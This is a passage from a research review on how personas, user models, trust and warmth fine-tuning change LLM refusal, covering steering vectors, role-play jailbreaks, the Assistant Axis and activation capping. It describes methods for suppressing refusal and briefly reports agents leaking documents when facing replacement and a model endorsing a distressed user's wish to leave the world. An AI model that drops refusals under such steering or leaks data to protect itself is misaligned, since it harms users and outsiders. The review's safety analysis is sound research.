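The removals at layers 22 and 24 are more informative because the added vector has already passed through other layers by then. In Llama, removal at layer 22 recovered about 88% of the refusals lost to steering, and removal at layer 24 recovered about 50%. In Qwen, removal at layer 22 raised refusal slightly above its normal level, and removal at layer 24 recovered only about 17%. Most of the vector's effect on refusal was therefore still reversible two layers after the addition, but by layer 24 a large part had passed into other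 directions or had already influenced the answer. Removing a random direction at layer 22 restored no refusals, so removing a direction does not by itself cause them. This is a weak control, though, because a random direction contains almost none of the compliant vector.

These results show that a change as late as layer 20 can prevent a refusal the model would otherwise have given, but not that personas normally affect refusals that late. The effect had to appear late because a vector added at layer 20 can only change what comes after it. Finding where the persona normally affects whether a refusal is expressed would require adding the vector at many layers and comparing the results.

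### Can the overlap be ruled out?

The researchers reject direct cancellation as an explanation because the compliant vector is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction. Its cosines are the −0.18 and −0.28 given earlier, but a long vector can still push hard against refusal at such angles. Llama's compliant vector has a length of 4.94 at layer 20, and Qwen's has a length of 36.72. The researchers rescaled each one to match a reference vector before steering. If the reference vectors were of similar length, the push against refusal was about

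$$3 \times 4.94 \times 0.18 \approx 2.7 \quad\text{in Llama, and}\quad 3 \times 36.72 \times 0.28 \approx 31 \quad\text{in Qwen}$$

Whether a push of 2.7 is large enough to stop a refusal depends on how far apart harmful and harmless requests are along the refusal direction at that layer, which a cosine does not measure.

The removal tests don't distinguish the two accounts either. Removing the compliant direction also removes the part of the added vector that points against refusal, so refusal should recover under both. A better test would subtract the refusal component from the compliant vector before adding it. When Li, Fastowski and colleagues did this with vectors for nine other behaviours, most of the change in attack success remained. That result is consistent with something like a gate, but also with further refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter standard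 than a right angle between directions. Under their standard, called representational independence, removing either direction must leave the other equally present in the activations throughout the network. A small cosine doesn't show that the compliant vector meets this standard.

### Compliance and kindness

The way the researchers built the compliant vector makes its suppression of refusal less surprising. They compared the model's activations under two sets of system prompts. One set told the model to give complete, concrete answers without warnings or refusals. The other told it to be evasive, to treat questions as dangerous and, in one case, to "always deflect, redirect, or refuse". The resulting vector runs from withholding information to giving it. It could reasonably be seen as another refusal direction with the sign reversed, in which case the experiment shows that steering against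 refusal reduces refusal.

The same paper contains vectors much closer to prosocial traits. The researchers extracted vectors for four pairs of opposing traits: nurturing and evil, supportive and callous, patient and hostile, and diplomatic and arrogant. GPT-4o rated the steered answers from 0 to 100 for hostility, emotional attunement and coherence. The four prosocial vectors raised attunement, the four antisocial ones raised hostility, and opposite traits produced roughly mirror-image changes. This experiment tested tone, and all the refusal experiments used the compliant vector, so the paper gives no evidence on whether a nurturing or patient persona suppresses refusal.

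### When role-play prompts succeed

A prompt alone can also change the persona, as in jailbreaks that have the model play a character. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) examined where refusal is lost in such cases. They took harmful requests from two benchmarks, wrote a harmless counterpart to each on the same topic, and sent both to models from three families, with and without surrounding role-play text.

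For requests that the model refused when they were plain, they measured how well the role-play preserved the internal difference between harmful and harmless. Let $r$ be the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests without role-play, and $\delta$ the same difference with it. The score is

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means that the original difference is as strong as before, and 0 means that it has disappeared along its original direction. For example, if $r = (2, 0)$ and $\delta = (0.5, 1)$, the score is 0.25, even though $\delta$ is still more than half as long as $r$.

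When the role-play succeeded, the difference remained strong at the words of the request but weakened at the formatting tokens that introduce the answer. Earlier work had found that activations at these tokens reflect whether the model will refuse. The difference weakened more for requests where the role-play reversed the refusal than for those the model still refused. Adding the lost difference back at these tokens restored refusals.

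This supports part of the gate account, since the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and still answers them. But the refusal signal is already weak before the model writes its first word. The failure seems to occur between recognising harm and building up a refusal, which is earlier than the gate that *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona* describes. The restoration test is less decisive than it looks, because adding a difference between harmful and harmless requests tends to cause refusals regardless of what had suppressed them. The character was also only part of the role-play. Chowdhury and colleagues varied the persona, the scenario and the output instructions separately, and found that the effect of each depended on which of the others were present.

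*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) links successful attacks to an "evil" persona vector, using a model fine-tuned to be evil. Successful jailbreaks that matched the persona raised activation along the vector, while plain malicious requests that failed left it near its usual level. But the activations were averaged over the response, so a harmful response may score higher than a refusal just because of its content. The result therefore doesn't show that the persona came first and caused the compliance.

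### One direction under two personas

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) compare personas more directly. They repeatedly asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between two tasks and used its choices to score how much it favoured each of several thousand tasks. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts this score from the model's activations. The probe's weights form a direction, which they call the preference vector. Adding it to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other made Gemma choose the first task almost every time.

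They also added the vector, scaled to 3% of the length of an average activation, while Gemma answered harmful requests. With a prompt that described a cruel character, steering raised compliance from 0% to 95%. With no persona prompt, compliance under the same steering was 45%. In a separate test without a persona prompt, a somewhat longer vector raised compliance from 0% to 65%, with 20 trials at each setting. If the main comparison also used 20 trials per setting, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 76 to 99% with the cruel persona and 26 to 66% with no persona prompt, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

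Prompting Gemma to play the cruel character did not produce compliance by itself. Without steering, Gemma often declined to play the role, and steering made it adopt the role more fully. Gemma's rated evilness on open-ended questions rose from 3.1 to 4.9, where 1 is the lowest score. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the harmful compliance follows from this change of persona. That can't explain the default assistant's 45% compliance, because its rated evilness stayed at about 1 at every steering strength. The vector seems to weaken refusal by itself and to weaken it further when the persona is cruel.

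A persona may also change how the model evaluates a request, which would happen before any gate on expressing a refusal. The researchers supplied answers to harmful and harmless requests and applied the probe at the end of each answer. With the default assistant, the harmless answers scored 4.5 points higher than the harmful ones. With the cruel persona, the harmful answers scored 1.2 points higher. At the end of the request, before any answer, the persona narrowed the gap but did not reverse it.

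The evidence comes from one model, Gemma. The probe predicted choices slightly better on Qwen-3.5-122B than on Gemma, but steering with its direction moved choices by only about 0.06 on Qwen, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Removing the direction from Gemma left 98 to 99% of its choices unchanged, so Gemma does not depend on it to choose. The personas used for steering included the cruel character, a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian and a slacker, but none was chosen for its kindness.

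### The Assistant Axis

A trained chat model already has a persona, that of a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved away from it. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They also recorded the models' answers as themselves. The axis is the difference between the two averages:

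$$v_A = \bar h_{\text{default assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{role-play}}$$

Moving the activations along $v_A$ makes them more like those of the default assistant, and moving them against it makes them more like those of a character. When the researchers steered the models slightly against $v_A$, the models more often claimed to be human or gave themselves a new name. With strong steering, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose.

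The researchers then tested the models on 1,100 pairs of a harmful question and a prompt that assigns the model a persona likely to answer it. Depending on the model, 65.3 to 88.5% of responses were harmful, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% when the model got the question alone. Steering towards the assistant end of the axis reduced harmful responses significantly, but it increased refusals only slightly and only in some models. Most often, the model still engaged with the question but redirected it towards something harmless, such as a legal boycott instead of sabotage. The axis therefore seems to affect the kind of answer the model gives more than whether it refuses, and a study that counted only refusals would have missed most of the reduction in harmful responses.

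To test whether moving away from the assistant makes harmful answers more likely, Lu and colleagues opened conversations with Qwen by giving it a role and an unrelated question, recorded its position on the axis, and then asked a harmful question. They used 2,750 openings and 440 harmful questions. Openings that put the model further from the assistant led to more harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. This accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation, so the character the model has moved towards also matters a lot. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The model very rarely gave harmful answers when it was near the assistant end.

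Models also drift without being assigned a role. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the nature of AI, where a developer might also want more warmth. In one conversation, Llama expressed increasing closeness to a distressed user and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

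### Limiting the drift

Constant steering towards the assistant would alter every response. Lu and colleagues instead proposed activation capping, which intervenes only when the model has moved too far. If $v$ is the axis rescaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed, the method replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

If $\tau$ is 5 and an activation's position on the axis is 2, the minimum is −3, so the method adds 3 units of $v$ to bring the position up to 5. An activation at 7 stays as it is. The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-play data and applied the cap at eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama.

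Capping reduced harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability, including mathematics and emotional intelligence. The reduction is relative, so if 65 to 89% of responses were harmful before, about 26 to 35% would still be harmful with the cap. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the gain may be smaller on new attacks. When they replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped model identified the signs of crisis and suggested contact with other people.

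The threshold may need to be set separately for each language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary answers lay below the threshold set for English, so capping at that threshold would alter even harmless conversations. Steering towards the assistant still lowered harmful answers to a role-play jailbreak from 51.1% to 22.9% across the nine languages they tested.

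It is unclear whether a kinder persona counts as drift. In Llama 3.3 70B, the traits most similar to the default assistant include patient, diplomatic and supportive, three of the four prosocial traits that *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona* tested only for tone. Steering towards them might bring the model closer to the assistant and make it safer. But the compliant vector, which had a cosine similarity of about +0.1 with the Assistant Axis in both smaller models, moved them slightly towards the assistant end while their refusal rates fell. A cap that acts only on movement away from the assistant would probably not have prevented that fall.

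## Does it matter what kind of person the model takes the user to be?

A model has a persona that may control whether it expresses a refusal, but it also forms an estimate of what its user is like. A locked-out tenant and a burglar could ask the same question about opening a lock, and the model usually can't check which of them is asking. If steering with a "kindness" vector makes a model answer harmful requests, the model may have become more obliging. Or it may now treat the user as a kind person who means no harm, possibly without any change in its own character.

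### Stated and steered users

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied whether Llama 2 13B chat's view of its user, which they call the user persona, affects what it refuses. They tested four prosocial users (curious, altruistic, power-avoidant and law-abiding), four antisocial ones (close-minded, selfish, power-seeking and unlawful), and, as a control, a user who prefers coffee to tea. Because Llama refused the blunt requests in AdvBench, they had another model rewrite them to sound less suspicious and used 100 of the rewrites. Without any persona, Llama responded to 39% of these.

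They gave Llama each persona in two ways. In the first, they put about 100 first-person statements, such as "I value intellectual integrity", before the request. In the second, they turned each statement into a yes-or-no question that a user might ask about themselves. They used contrastive activation addition to extract a vector from the answers "Yes" and "No", then added or subtracted it at layer 13 of 40, where steering worked best. The table gives the percentage of requests that Llama responded to.

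| User persona | Stated in the prompt | Steered toward | Steered away from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 46 | 39 | 34 |
| Altruistic | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Power-avoidant | 39 | 41 | 35 |
| Law-abiding | 35 | 38 | 34 |
| Close-minded | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Selfish | 27 | 23 | 53 |
| Power-seeking | 26 | 30 | 42 |
| Unlawful | 13 | 32 | 48 |
| Prefers coffee | 42 | 45 | 40 |

Stating the user's persona in the prompt mostly made Llama refuse more. All four antisocial descriptions lowered the response rate, and among the prosocial ones only "curious" raised it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the model discounts users who praise themselves. The prompts also made Llama refuse harmless requests, whereas steering mainly affected harmful ones, though only about a tenth of the requests were harmless.

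Steering could raise or lower the response rate. Steering away from an antisocial user raised it from a baseline of 39% to 48% on average, while steering toward a prosocial user left it unchanged. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say in their slides that making the model believe its user is prosocial makes it more likely to reveal sensitive information. At layer 13, this is true only in comparison with steering away from the same prosocial persona, and it is not true for the altruistic user. The slides also highlight a rate of 52% for steering away from "selfish", but the figure in the paper's full results is 53%. Either figure is about 14 points above the baseline.

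Much of this could be noise or general disturbance, since steering toward a coffee drinker raised the response rate by 6 points, more than steering toward any prosocial user did. With 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval around the baseline runs from about 30% to 49%, so most of the individual changes in the table are within the range of chance. The selfish vector is the clearest exception. Adding it gave a response rate of 23% and subtracting it gave 53%, a gap of 30 points, compared with 5 points for the coffee vector.

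A higher response rate doesn't always mean more harm. The automatic judge counted any response that started to answer or showed willingness to. It agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, which was not very well (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Rewriting had also removed most of the danger from some requests. One asked for a blog post on the benefits of a restrictive diet. Llama refused when steered toward seeing the user as selfish, and wrote the post when steered away from that view.

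The pattern was less clear in preliminary tests on Gemma 7B. These tests counted a request as answered if steering at any of the tested layers produced an answer. As expected, Gemma answered more requests when steered toward an altruistic user (81%) than when steered away from one (64%). But the coffee vector produced a slightly larger gap (78% against 58%), the selfish vector made almost no difference (59% against 61%), and steering toward a power-seeking user made Gemma answer more requests, the opposite of what was expected.

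Stated personas may also matter less in newer models. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 16 models 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability, and measured false refusals. The personas had less effect in more capable models, and the choice of model and task had a large influence. However, the personas describe demographic groups, and none describes a kind or selfish person.

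### What the angles predicted

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tested whether a persona vector's similarity to a refusal vector predicts its effect. They built the refusal vector the same way as the persona vectors, from yes-or-no questions about declining to answer, and compared them at layer 13. The cosine similarity was 0.88 for selfish, 0.76 for power-seeking and 0.74 for unlawful, compared with an average of 0.59 across all the personas. Subtracting vectors more similar to the refusal vector tended to raise the response rate more, as the overlap hypothesis predicts.

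These similarities are far larger than those between trait vectors and refusal in other studies, probably because of how the researchers built the vectors. Each vector is a "Yes" minus a "No", so they all contain the difference between the two words. Even the vectors for refusing and for fulfilling a request, which have opposite meanings, were very similar up to layer 7. The differences between personas are therefore more informative than the similarity values.

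The shared wording may also explain the asymmetry. Steering toward an unselfish user adds a "Yes", while steering away from a selfish one adds a "No", even though the two should have the same effect. Ghandeharioun and colleagues similarly suggest that the model represents opposite concepts asymmetrically.

Overlap with this refusal vector can't fully explain the effect, because subtracting the vector itself raised the response rate to only 42%. The researchers conclude that changing the user persona works better than acting on refusal directly. But that conclusion depends on a weak refusal vector, since removing the refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues largely stopped refusal.

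### Charitable readings

According to Ghandeharioun and colleagues, a model that represents its user favorably interprets a dangerous request more charitably. They tested this with Patchscopes, a method that has a model describe its own activations in words. They steered Llama at layer 13 while it processed a request and copied an activation from that layer. They then inserted the copy into a second prompt in place of placeholder tokens and had the model explain the motivation for the request.

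After steering away from "selfish", the explanations were innocent. When the request was for misinformation about a current event, the model wrote that the user wanted a fictional study as a thought experiment for readers. After steering toward "selfish", it was more likely to describe bad motives. To put a number on the difference, the researchers had the model complete a sentence about the user's motives and compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word:

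$$s = \frac{p_{\text{good}} - p_{\text{bad}}}{p_{\text{good}} + p_{\text{bad}}}$$

If "good" has a probability of 6% and "bad" 2%, the score is 0.5. The steered score minus the unsteered score was higher after steering away from "selfish" than after steering toward it.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they copied the activation from the same layer where they added the vector. The copy is just the original activation plus or minus the selfish vector, before any later layer has processed it. When given the second prompt, the model may simply have described the vector, which would produce an unselfish description whether or not the model had reinterpreted the request. Copying from a later layer would be a better test.

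The altruistic persona is also a problem for the account. When a neutral sentence replaced the request, steering toward "altruistic" and steering away from "selfish" both produced descriptions of people who ask for consent and respect privacy. But steering toward "altruistic" left the response rate at 38%, so a charitable view of the user was evidently not enough to weaken refusal.

The researchers also decoded answers from intermediate layers by skipping the later layers when the model chose its first token. No single layer gave a response rate above 40%, but 55% of requests got a response from at least one layer after the 13th. They infer that harmful content survives in the activations when the model refuses, and that different layers block different requests. However, counting a success at any layer gives each request many chances to succeed, so some of the increase may come from the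 judge's false positives.

### Inferred intent

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, took the model's view of its user from ordinary conversations instead of written descriptions. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user in some 58,000 conversations and attack prompts, covering 13 attributes such as gender, income and intent. They then trained two matrices. The first, $A$, compresses the activation $h$ at the end of a conversation into 128 numbers, and the second, $B$, writes these into a copy of the model that sees only the question:

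$$u = A h, \qquad h'_{\text{copy}} = h_{\text{copy}} + B u$$

Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the copy gives the same answers as the original. The copy doesn't receive the conversation, so it can only get information about the user through $u$.

To change the inferred intent, they subtracted the average $u$ for users the model had judged adversarial from the average for users it had judged benign, and inserted the difference into Llama-3.1-8B while it read requests from StrongREJECT. The refusal rate fell from 98% to 62%. Random vectors of the same size lowered it to 87%, as did changing the user's inferred gender. About 11 of the 36 percentage points therefore came from disturbing the model in general, and the other 25 depended on the direction of the change. The average specificity of the answers also rose from 1.9 to 3.3 on a scale of 1 to 5, so gibberish does not explain the drop in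 refusals.

It is less clear what the direction represents. It was almost the same as the directions for a user who trusts AI, tolerates its errors or writes in a conversational style, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 among the four. It may also carry information about the request, since much of the evidence that a user is adversarial comes from what the user asks for, and more than half of the training texts were attack prompts. In a separate test on 390 forbidden questions, a request's position along the intent direction predicted refusal with 88% accuracy, but a measure of the request's harmfulness might have done the same. Extracting the direction from conversations in which the assistant refuses both good and bad users would help separate intent from refusal.

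Holmov and colleagues' work also suggests why stated and steered personas differed so much in Llama 2. They trained classifiers to read user attributes from activations after explicit statements such as "I don't have much money". On Llama-3.1-8B, the classifiers scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements but only 0.43 on attributes the model had inferred from natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. A model's activations apparently differ depending on whether the user states an attribute or the model infers it.

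### Trust in the user

A model can also trust a user more or less without refusing anything. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) define trust as the assistant's willingness to act on a claim it can't check. They built 2,000 conversations, each with two helpful replies, one trusting and one distrustful. In one conversation, a user says they have told the other volunteers to delete their local copies of some code and asks for the command to overwrite the shared version. The trusting reply gives that command, and the distrustful reply gives a safer one that stops if someone has added new work. Because both replies help with the same request, the contrast between them should contain little refusal.

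In six models from the Qwen3.5, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 families, they trained a vector for every layer so that adding the vectors made the trusting reply more likely and subtracting them made the distrustful one more likely. Vectors learned from these everyday exchanges also affected agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Lowering trust reduced harmful behaviour in every model on all three safety benchmarks. On requests for harmful multi-step tasks, Llama-3.1-70B's harm score fell from 25.5% to 11.2% at the strongest setting. Raising trust increased harmful behaviour in most models.

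The trust vectors were nearly orthogonal to refusal and sycophancy directions from earlier work, and steering along those directions did not have the same effect on the safety benchmarks. Trust therefore seems partly separate from both refusal and sycophancy. Steering toward distrust lowered performance on harmless tasks at the strongest setting, especially in the Olmo models, but at half that strength performance barely changed in most models.

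Raising trust seems to affect whether a model complies with what others ask, including harmful requests from users, but it did not make the models worse in general. In tests where an agent learns that it is about to be replaced, raising trust led the agent to leak more documents when an outsider asked for them. Blackmail, which nobody had requested, did not become more common.

### Whose trait does a vector represent?

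Lasnier and colleagues trained one set of vectors on the user's last message and another on the assistant's reply, using the same conversations. Both changed how trusting the replies were, but the two sets were nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities between −0.06 and 0.17. Chance differences between training runs don't explain this. In Qwen3.5-9B, vectors trained on the user's message in four languages had similarities of 0.56 to 0.64 with one another, compared with 0.14 between the user and assistant vectors. So vectors with the same name can differ depending on whether they were trained on the user's words or the assistant's.

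A study that calls a vector "prosocial" should say whose trait it represents and give evidence for that. A sentence about liking to help people could describe the assistant, the user or a character in a story, and training data can create the same ambiguity when the user writes the unfriendly turn. Ghandeharioun and colleagues checked whether their vectors changed the model's view of the user. They steered only the user's message, "Hi", and measured whether the model was more likely to say it was true that the user had the trait. The vectors generally worked as intended. Asking the same question about the assistant would show whether a vector also changed how the model describes itself.

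Li and colleagues' prosocial vector, which made Llama-3.1-8B comply with most harmful requests, needs both checks. If the vector made the model treat its users as kind, misplaced trust could explain part of this compliance. It could also explain why the system prompt, which described only the assistant, was much safer. But misplaced trust can't be the full explanation, because the opposite vector weakened refusal nearly as much, even though it should have made the model suspicious of its users.

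## Does fine-tuning for warmth weaken refusal?

Unlike a prompt or a steering vector, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so any damage it does to refusal is lasting. Two research groups have tested how fine-tuning a model to be warm affects refusal, and their findings seem to conflict. One found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The other reports that warmth training makes models more likely to comply with them.

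### Warm models that still refused

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o) to sound warmer. They started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 model responses. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each response to sound like a close, supportive friend while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten responses for two passes through the data.

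Across four sets of factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4 to 35%. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. The warm models were also more sycophantic. When the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

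The researchers tested refusal to check whether fine-tuning had damaged the models' safety training in general. All five warm models refused AdvBench requests about as often as the originals did. A language model judged whether each response began to answer the request or showed willingness to do so. The study's first version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports that this judge agreed with each of two human raters on 91.9% of 235 sampled responses. Errors by the judge are therefore unlikely to hide a large change.

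Two features of the design made a loss of refusal less likely to appear. First, the researchers sorted the conversations into six types, including refusals, and sampled equally from each. They included refusals deliberately because leaving them out might have taught the models not to refuse. About a sixth of the sampled data therefore consisted of refusals, rewritten in a warm tone. Second, AdvBench is an easy test because its requests are so blunt. A model that refuses them by a wide margin can lose part of that margin without any change in its refusal rate.

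### Warm models that refused less

In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their first experiment compared four training sets of 1,431 examples each. EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv are existing collections of empathetic and supportive conversations. A third set follows earlier work by Lahnala and colleagues on empathetic data. The fourth comes from PersonaFuse, a collection of dialogues that show particular personality traits, and includes only those in which the user is low in agreeableness.

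They then sent each model 300 harmful requests in ten categories. They call the result a jailbreak success rate, but the requests were direct, with no added attack. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained none of about 30 refusal phrases.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.00 | 59.67 | 36.67 | 94.33 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75.00 | 88.33 | 59.00 | 89.67 |
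| ESConv | 55.33 | 44.33 | 41.00 | 84.67 |
| Lahnala-style | 78.00 | 83.67 | 79.33 | 88.67 |
| PersonaFuse, disagreeable users | 36.00 | 43.33 | 34.33 | 51.33 |

In three of the models, fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues raised the rate by 22 to 35 points and fine-tuning on the Lahnala-style data raised it by 24 to 43 points, changes far too large to be due to chance. ESConv had a smaller effect and lowered the rate in Mistral. Every training set lowered the rate in Llama.

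The Llama figures mean something different from the others, because the original model already failed to refuse 94.33% of the requests. Cheung and Yang almost certainly used the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no chat or safety training. The chat version refuses nearly all such requests, and in Korznikov and colleagues' tests it complied with none of the 100 in JailbreakBench. Cheung and Yang also include "Instruct" in the names of the Qwen and Mistral models but not in Llama's. They attribute the high rate to Llama's "minimal pre-existing safety alignment", and could find only 54 AdvBench requests that it refused.

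If a model refuses almost nothing before fine-tuning, warmth training can barely weaken its refusal, and fine-tuning on any polite conversation may teach it a few refusals. Its results therefore can't show whether warmth training weakens refusal in a finished chat model. Including them also makes the average improvement from the PersonaFuse data look larger than it is. In the three chat models, that data lowered the rate by 4, 16 and 2 points. With 300 requests, a difference of less than about 8 points between two such rates could be chance, so only the 16-point drop for Mistral is clear.

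### Blunt users and warm answers

The "low agreeableness" in Cheung and Yang's title describes the users in the training data, who are blunt, sceptical and resistant to social pressure, while the assistant stays warm. For example, if a user politely asks for an explanation of compound interest, the disagreeable version of that user might demand one without the usual sales talk, and the assistant would explain it calmly and kindly.

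In most friendly conversations, the assistant is warm and also does what the user wants, so a model trained on them may learn both habits together. Training on conversations where the assistant stays warm under pressure from a difficult user is meant to break this association, because the warmth in them does not depend on pleasing the user.

Cheung and Yang's first experiment can't test this idea well, because the four training sets differ in much more than the users' manner. Their second experiment is better controlled. They took conversations from the same source that Ibrahim and colleagues used and made three training sets of just over 3,000 examples each. In the first, GPT-4o rewrote only the responses, using Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions for warmth. In the second, it made the users blunt and left the responses unchanged. The third uses the full method, with blunt users and warm,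 de-escalating responses.

A second, red-team test had 265 requests, 165 of which used attacks such as persuasion. A response counted as harmful if a rule-based search found no signs of refusal in it. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of plain requests that got no refusal, and the second is the same percentage for the red-team test.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
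|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 / 78.5 | 60.7 / 78.1 | 38.0 / 67.2 | 95.7 / 87.9 |
| Warm responses | 49.0 / 32.1 | 36.0 / 78.1 | 51.7 / 76.6 | 56.3 / 82.3 |
| Blunt users | 35.7 / 30.6 | 32.3 / 77.0 | 18.0 / 63.8 | 22.3 / 71.3 |
| Blunt users, warm responses | 41.3 / 37.7 | 26.7 / 72.5 | 42.3 / 62.3 | 27.7 / 71.7 |

Cheung and Yang used Ibrahim and colleagues' recipe for warmth and also did not find a consistent loss of refusal. Warm responses alone raised the plain rate in Qwen and SmolLM3 but lowered it in Mistral. The average across these three chat models hardly changed, from 46.3% to 45.6%. On the red-team test, the rate rose only in SmolLM3 and fell by 46 points in Qwen.

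The full method had a lower plain rate than warm responses alone in all four models, but after Cheung and Yang corrected for testing four models, the difference was significant only in Llama. Their figures don't support their claim that the full method improved both scores on all four models. The plain rate rose slightly in Qwen and SmolLM3 compared with no training, and the red-team rate rose in Qwen compared with warm responses alone. They present a breakdown by type of harm as part of this experiment, but it seems to come from the first one. Its averages for the two trained versions of Llama, 89.67% and 51.33%, exactly match the first experiment's rates for EmpatheticDialogues and PersonaFuse.

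A third experiment used 1,000 examples from a collection of mental health conversations. Warm rewriting raised Qwen's plain rate from 51.0% to 74.0% but lowered SmolLM3's from 39.3% to 25.0%. The full method did better than warm rewriting in every model, although it still raised Qwen's rate from 51.0% to 66.0%.

Cheung and Yang report starting rates of 40.0%, 40.3% and 51.0% for the original Qwen model in their three experiments. These should be identical, because each experiment used the same 300 requests and a setting that makes the model's output deterministic. The 11-point gap arose without any training and is larger than several of the effects they were testing.

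### What the blunt users contribute

Cheung and Yang present the safety gain as a side effect of communication style, achieved without safety labels. But they instructed GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when needed and to avoid sycophantic agreement with unsafe framing when it wrote the de-escalating responses. They gave no similar instructions for the ordinary warm responses. The full method may therefore have done better because of these instructions rather than the users' bluntness. Cheung and Yang say that the source conversations contained no harmful requests or explicit refusals, in which case the instructions would rarely have applied. However, they also balanced the conversations by query type, and refusals were one of the types in Ibrahim and colleagues' procedure.

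The set with blunt users and original responses avoids this problem, and it had the lowest plain rate in three of the four models. But it lacks a control, because Cheung and Yang did not train any model on the same conversations with neither side rewritten. The original responses came from ChatGPT, and training on them might make a model refuse more regardless of the users' tone.

Only the assistant's side changed between the last two rows of the table, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of warm answers. Warm, de-escalating responses raised the plain rate by 24 points in SmolLM3 and by 5 to 6 points in Qwen and Llama, and lowered it by 6 points in Mistral. SmolLM3's answers did not become warmer, however, so its large rise is not good evidence that warm answers weaken refusal.

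Both research groups measured warmth with GPT-2, a small, older language model. It computes how probable a response would be after a warm introduction, such as "My friend said", and after a cold one, such as "The stranger said". For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the warmth per token is roughly

$$\text{warmth}(y) = \frac{\log p(y \mid \text{warm}) - \log p(y \mid \text{cold})}{T}$$

The score is positive if the response fits better after the warm introduction. The original SmolLM3 scored 0.027, and both trained versions scored 0.036. Although the trained versions were equally warm by this measure, one failed to refuse 18% of plain requests and the other 42%. Something else about the de-escalating responses must explain the gap, unless the measure doesn't capture the kind of warmth that affects refusal.

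Cheung and Yang chose low agreeableness from a pilot study. They fine-tuned Llama on ten sets of dialogues, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and picked the set with the lowest rate of non-refusal. They used the same 300 requests in the main experiments, so some of the advantage on Llama may be luck from picking the best of ten results. They acknowledge this and point to the other three models as their main evidence, but most of the gains on those models were small.

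### Refusal phrases and broken answers

Cheung and Yang's two scores measure whether a response looks like a refusal, not whether it gives harmful help. This matters for warmth training because different training sets teach models to open their answers differently. EmpatheticDialogues consists of short exchanges in which one person tells another about an emotional experience. A model trained on it might answer a harmful request with a sympathetic remark and a question, which gives no help but counts as a successful attack. Such answers could account for some of Qwen's rise from 40% to 75%. Other answers were clearly harmful. In one, a model trained on ordinary warm responses gave real suggestions for hurting someone while assuring the user of its support.

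The phrase detector could also make the de-escalating models look better than they are, because training that encourages apology may produce more of the phrases it detects. In two examples that Cheung and Yang give of safe answers to harmful requests, the model apologises and says that it doesn't understand the question or isn't an expert in the field, without ever saying that it won't help.

In a longer example, a user asks five questions about a security tool, and only the last is clearly harmful. The model trained with the full method begins all five answers with the same sentence and repeats a general description of the tool. Cheung and Yang count this as resisting the attack, but the model also fails to answer the harmless questions. The example comes from a pilot with 50 such conversations, scored by HarmBench's classifier. Attacks succeeded in three conversations (6%) with the ordinary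 warm model and one (2%) with the full method.

### Why the two studies disagree

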